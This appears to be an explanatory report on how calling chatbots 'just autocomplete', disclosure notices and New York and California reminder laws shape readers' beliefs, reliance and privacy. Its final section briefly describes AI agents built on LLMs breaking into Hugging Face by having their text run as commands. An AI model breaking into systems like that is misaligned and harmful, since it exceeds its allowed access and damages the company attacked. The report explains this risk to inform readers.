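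The effect may also depend on whether the writer denies that the chatbot thinks, that it feels or, as the Millbrook reporter did, both. People in the quiz experiment relied more on ChatGPT if they thought it intelligent and less if they thought it had feelings, so "it does not think" might reduce reliance, while "it does not feel" might slightly increase it.

### A video about next-word prediction

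Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented LLMs as machines that "simply predict what word comes next", another as useful tools, and the third as companions that care about their users. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities.

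The machine video describes LLMs in mechanical terms but doesn't dismiss them, because it never says that they can't think. The narrator even uses human terms, saying that LLMs have "learned" from conversations and that a mechanism called attention helps them "pay attention" to clues.

The machine video didn't lower people's belief in LLMs' mental capacities, though the companion video raised it, to an average of 2.76 against 2.40 for everyone else. People who watched the machine video did feel more positive about LLMs than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48), and more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). This looks a little like reassurance, although their trust in what LLMs produce did not clearly rise.

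People who watched the machine video also did not rely on an LLM more. In a second study, in August 2025, 604 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One contradictory answer stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was completely banned. People who had watched the machine video agreed with Theta 75% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had watched no video.

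The machine video made a difference only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched the video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting LLMs as machines may make people more vigilant. Vigilance didn't help people find the right answer in this experiment, because the self-contradictory answers were right as often as the consistent ones. In everyday use, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong.

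These results also bear on the writer's credibility. Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers but only 62% of its self-contradictory ones, so people can spot a contradiction in a text of about 100 words and think less of the source because of it. A reporter who writes both "does not think" and "thought" probably loses less credibility, because readers can take "thought" as a figure of speech, while they can't reconcile a ban on diving with permission to dive that way.

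A news reader also gets much less explanation than these participants did. A five-minute account of how LLMs choose words gives people more to reason with than a brief remark such as "it is only a program." Chen and colleagues say it is unclear which message would prevail when messages about AI conflict.

Outright denials can change beliefs when nothing contradicts them. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people watched a video saying either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Belief in robot minds averaged 6.36 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. People also found the speaker more convincing and knowledgeable in the second video. Those who saw the denial expected to feel less comfortable in shops and restaurants staffed by robots, which counts against the idea that denials reassure. But the study compared two opposite claims, so the first video may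 have raised people's comfort without the denial lowering it. People may also want different things from a robot waiter and a chatbot.

### Notices that a chatbot is an AI

Chatbot conversations can also include denials, such as the notice "I am an AI". Researchers have studied these more than denials in writing about chatbots. In *CompanionSim*, by Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), 628 Americans each read and rated about 15 simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most conversations, the chatbot followed an instruction to behave in a particular way, such as claiming to have emotions, claiming to think, or making clear that it was an AI. In the others, it had no such instruction.

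Readers liked the chatbot less when it pointed out that it was an AI, and were less willing to rely on it for information. They were also less willing to rely on it when it claimed to think. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a chatbot makes both statements, because the researchers aimed for only one kind of behavior in each conversation.

Like newspaper readers, these participants were reading about someone else's conversation instead of having their own. But readers who already know that a chatbot is an AI may get tired of the chatbot repeating it, and a reporter's denial might not have that effect.

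Other research on such notices has had mixed results. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) summarizes research in which some notices made people more cautious, but telling customers they were dealing with a chatbot did not necessarily make it seem less helpful. This isn't surprising, because users can't learn from "I am an AI" how often the answers are wrong. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is more relevant, but even that may not be enough to protect users from the effects of anthropomorphism, according to a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog.

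People can also respond to a human label they don't believe. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people talked to two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Most participants suspected that both were chatbots. They still wrote more to Sam and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting, though they didn't trust Sam significantly more. If the result holds in a larger group, it suggests that human terms may still affect readers who know that a chatbot is a program.

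### Reminders in New York and California

New York and California require such notices from companion chatbots, which are offered as friends or partners. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026). According to Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, the chatbot has to tell users that it isn't human and "is unable to feel human emotion", and it has to repeat this at least once every three hours. California passed a similar law in October 2025 that focuses more narrowly on minors. It requires "clear and conspicuous" notices that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", as quoted in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025).

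California requires a notice of what the product is, while New York also requires a statement that it has no human emotions. A New York user could therefore read "I missed you" from a chatbot and, a moment later, read that it has no human emotions. This makes New York an obvious place for researchers to study the effect of combining human terms with denial.

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, doubt that the reminders will work. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their opinion paper of February 2026. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human, and form strong attachments anyway. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to deepen attachment,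 so a reminder could strengthen the bond that legislators want to weaken.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants were more willing to confide in a chatbot that seemed to have real feelings, while others preferred one that was clearly not human because they felt less judged.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry more about people who are already isolated. Reminding someone that their only source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect less risk in less emotional conversations. They want research on how to word reminders and when to pause them, but don't oppose all reminders.

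Their warning is plausible, but they didn't test any reminders. Reminders might still help attached users who know they are talking to a program, just as drivers who know the speed limit may slow down when they pass a sign. A proper test would randomly assign users to receive reminders or not, then track their attachment and distress for several months.

The danger to isolated users hardly applies to someone reading about a chatbot in a newspaper, but the argument about confiding is more relevant. A reader who learns that a chatbot is "only a program" may conclude that nobody will see what she types, and tell it about her illness or her debts. But Higley reports that companion platforms lack the legal duties of confidentiality that therapists have. Even if a chatbot has no mind, saying so can give readers a false sense of privacy.

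### What people remember of a denial

Psychologists have studied whether people remember a denied statement as true. Maciuszek and Polczyk had people listen to a description of a house that mentioned some objects and said others were absent. A week later, participants were more likely to remember an object as present if the description had said it was absent than if the description had never mentioned it. One explanation is that they remembered the object but forgot that it was described as absent.

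Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004) found that people remember a denial more accurately when the denied word has an obvious opposite. They can store "not warm" as "cold", but without such a word they have to remember the original idea with a "not" attached, and they can forget the "not". "Think" has no everyday opposite, so a reader told that a chatbot does not think may remember only "chatbot" and "think".

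However, denying something can also weaken memory. In four experiments, Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) showed people things and then asked about their features. Someone who has seen a person drink white wine and correctly answers "no" to "was it red wine?" may later be more likely to forget that the person drank wine at all. These participants made the denial themselves, though, while a newspaper reader only reads one. They also forgot something they had seen, and did not come to believe what they had denied.

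In related research on corrections, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) notes that people go on using a discredited cause to explain a news event after it has been corrected. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* found that a specific advance warning about this effect reduced it more than a general reminder that facts aren't always checked. Adding a plausible alternative explanation to the specific warning reduced the effect further but didn't remove it.

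Replacing a false idea may correct it better than only negating it. 1Cademy's second-hand summary, *Results of Experiment 1 of "Correcting the unknown"*, reports that people who read a negated correction mentioned the false idea more often than people who read a replacement. In the follow-up experiment, according to 1Cademy, a negated correction did no significantly better than no correction.

The Millbrook reporter's equivalent of a replacement would be "the chatbot treated the holiday as a Friday". Unlike "it does not think", this wording gives readers another way to understand the mistake.

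These experiments mostly concerned definite facts, such as whether a house contained an object. Whether a chatbot thinks is less definite, and many readers already have an opinion about it. The reporter in a news article may also keep using human terms after the denial, which should make the denial harder to remember. The memory research therefore gives modest support to the idea that readers can remember the human terms after forgetting the denial. A researcher testing this in news articles should question readers both immediately and a week later.

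### Autocomplete that breaks into computers

A reader may hear that chatbots are "just autocomplete" and also that AI agents running on the same kind of model broke into Hugging Face. Both descriptions can be roughly right. An LLM produces text piece by piece, but other software can run some of that text as commands and feed the results back to the model as more text. By repeating these steps many times, a system that predicts words can break into another company's computers.

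The word "just" is misleading in the claim that a chatbot "just predicts the next word". *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments on LLMs, arguing that next-word prediction explains the mechanism but doesn't let researchers predict what a model will do. Someone who knows only how an LLM chooses words can't work out whether it will give a correct diagnosis or get past a company's security.

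Each message can push a reader too far in either direction, depending on the decision.

| Decision | Possible error after "just autocomplete" | Possible error after the break-in story |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to follow medical advice | Ignoring a good answer | Accepting a bad answer, because the system seems brilliant |
| Whether to give an agent access to email | Giving it too much access, because it seems harmless | Refusing even limited, supervised access |
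| Whether to tell it a secret | Telling it too much, because nobody seems to be listening | Leaving out details that it needs to be useful |
| Whether to support safety rules | Seeing nothing that needs regulating | Supporting rules against a machine's supposed wish to escape and neglecting the company's security |

Someone who hears both messages can rely too much on an agent's answers while underestimating the damage it could do. Ana, the Millbrook clerk, might let an agent send emails from the council's account because it is "just autocomplete", then not check the recycling dates it gives because anything that can break into a company must be clever. If she applied each message to the other decision, she would check the dates and restrict the agent's access.

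A single trust score could miss this, because Ana could trust a system's answers but fear its actions, or the reverse. Researchers would learn more by asking her separately which answers she would check and which accounts she would let the system use.

Writers may not have to choose one description. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, thinks people should "shift freely between multiple metaphors" when they think about chatbots, according to the university's *Altering our language can help us deal with the intelligence of chatbots*. This is good advice if the writer explains what each description is for. If Ana read "The model predicts text, but OpenAI had connected it to software that could run commands," she would know why she should check its answers and limit its access.
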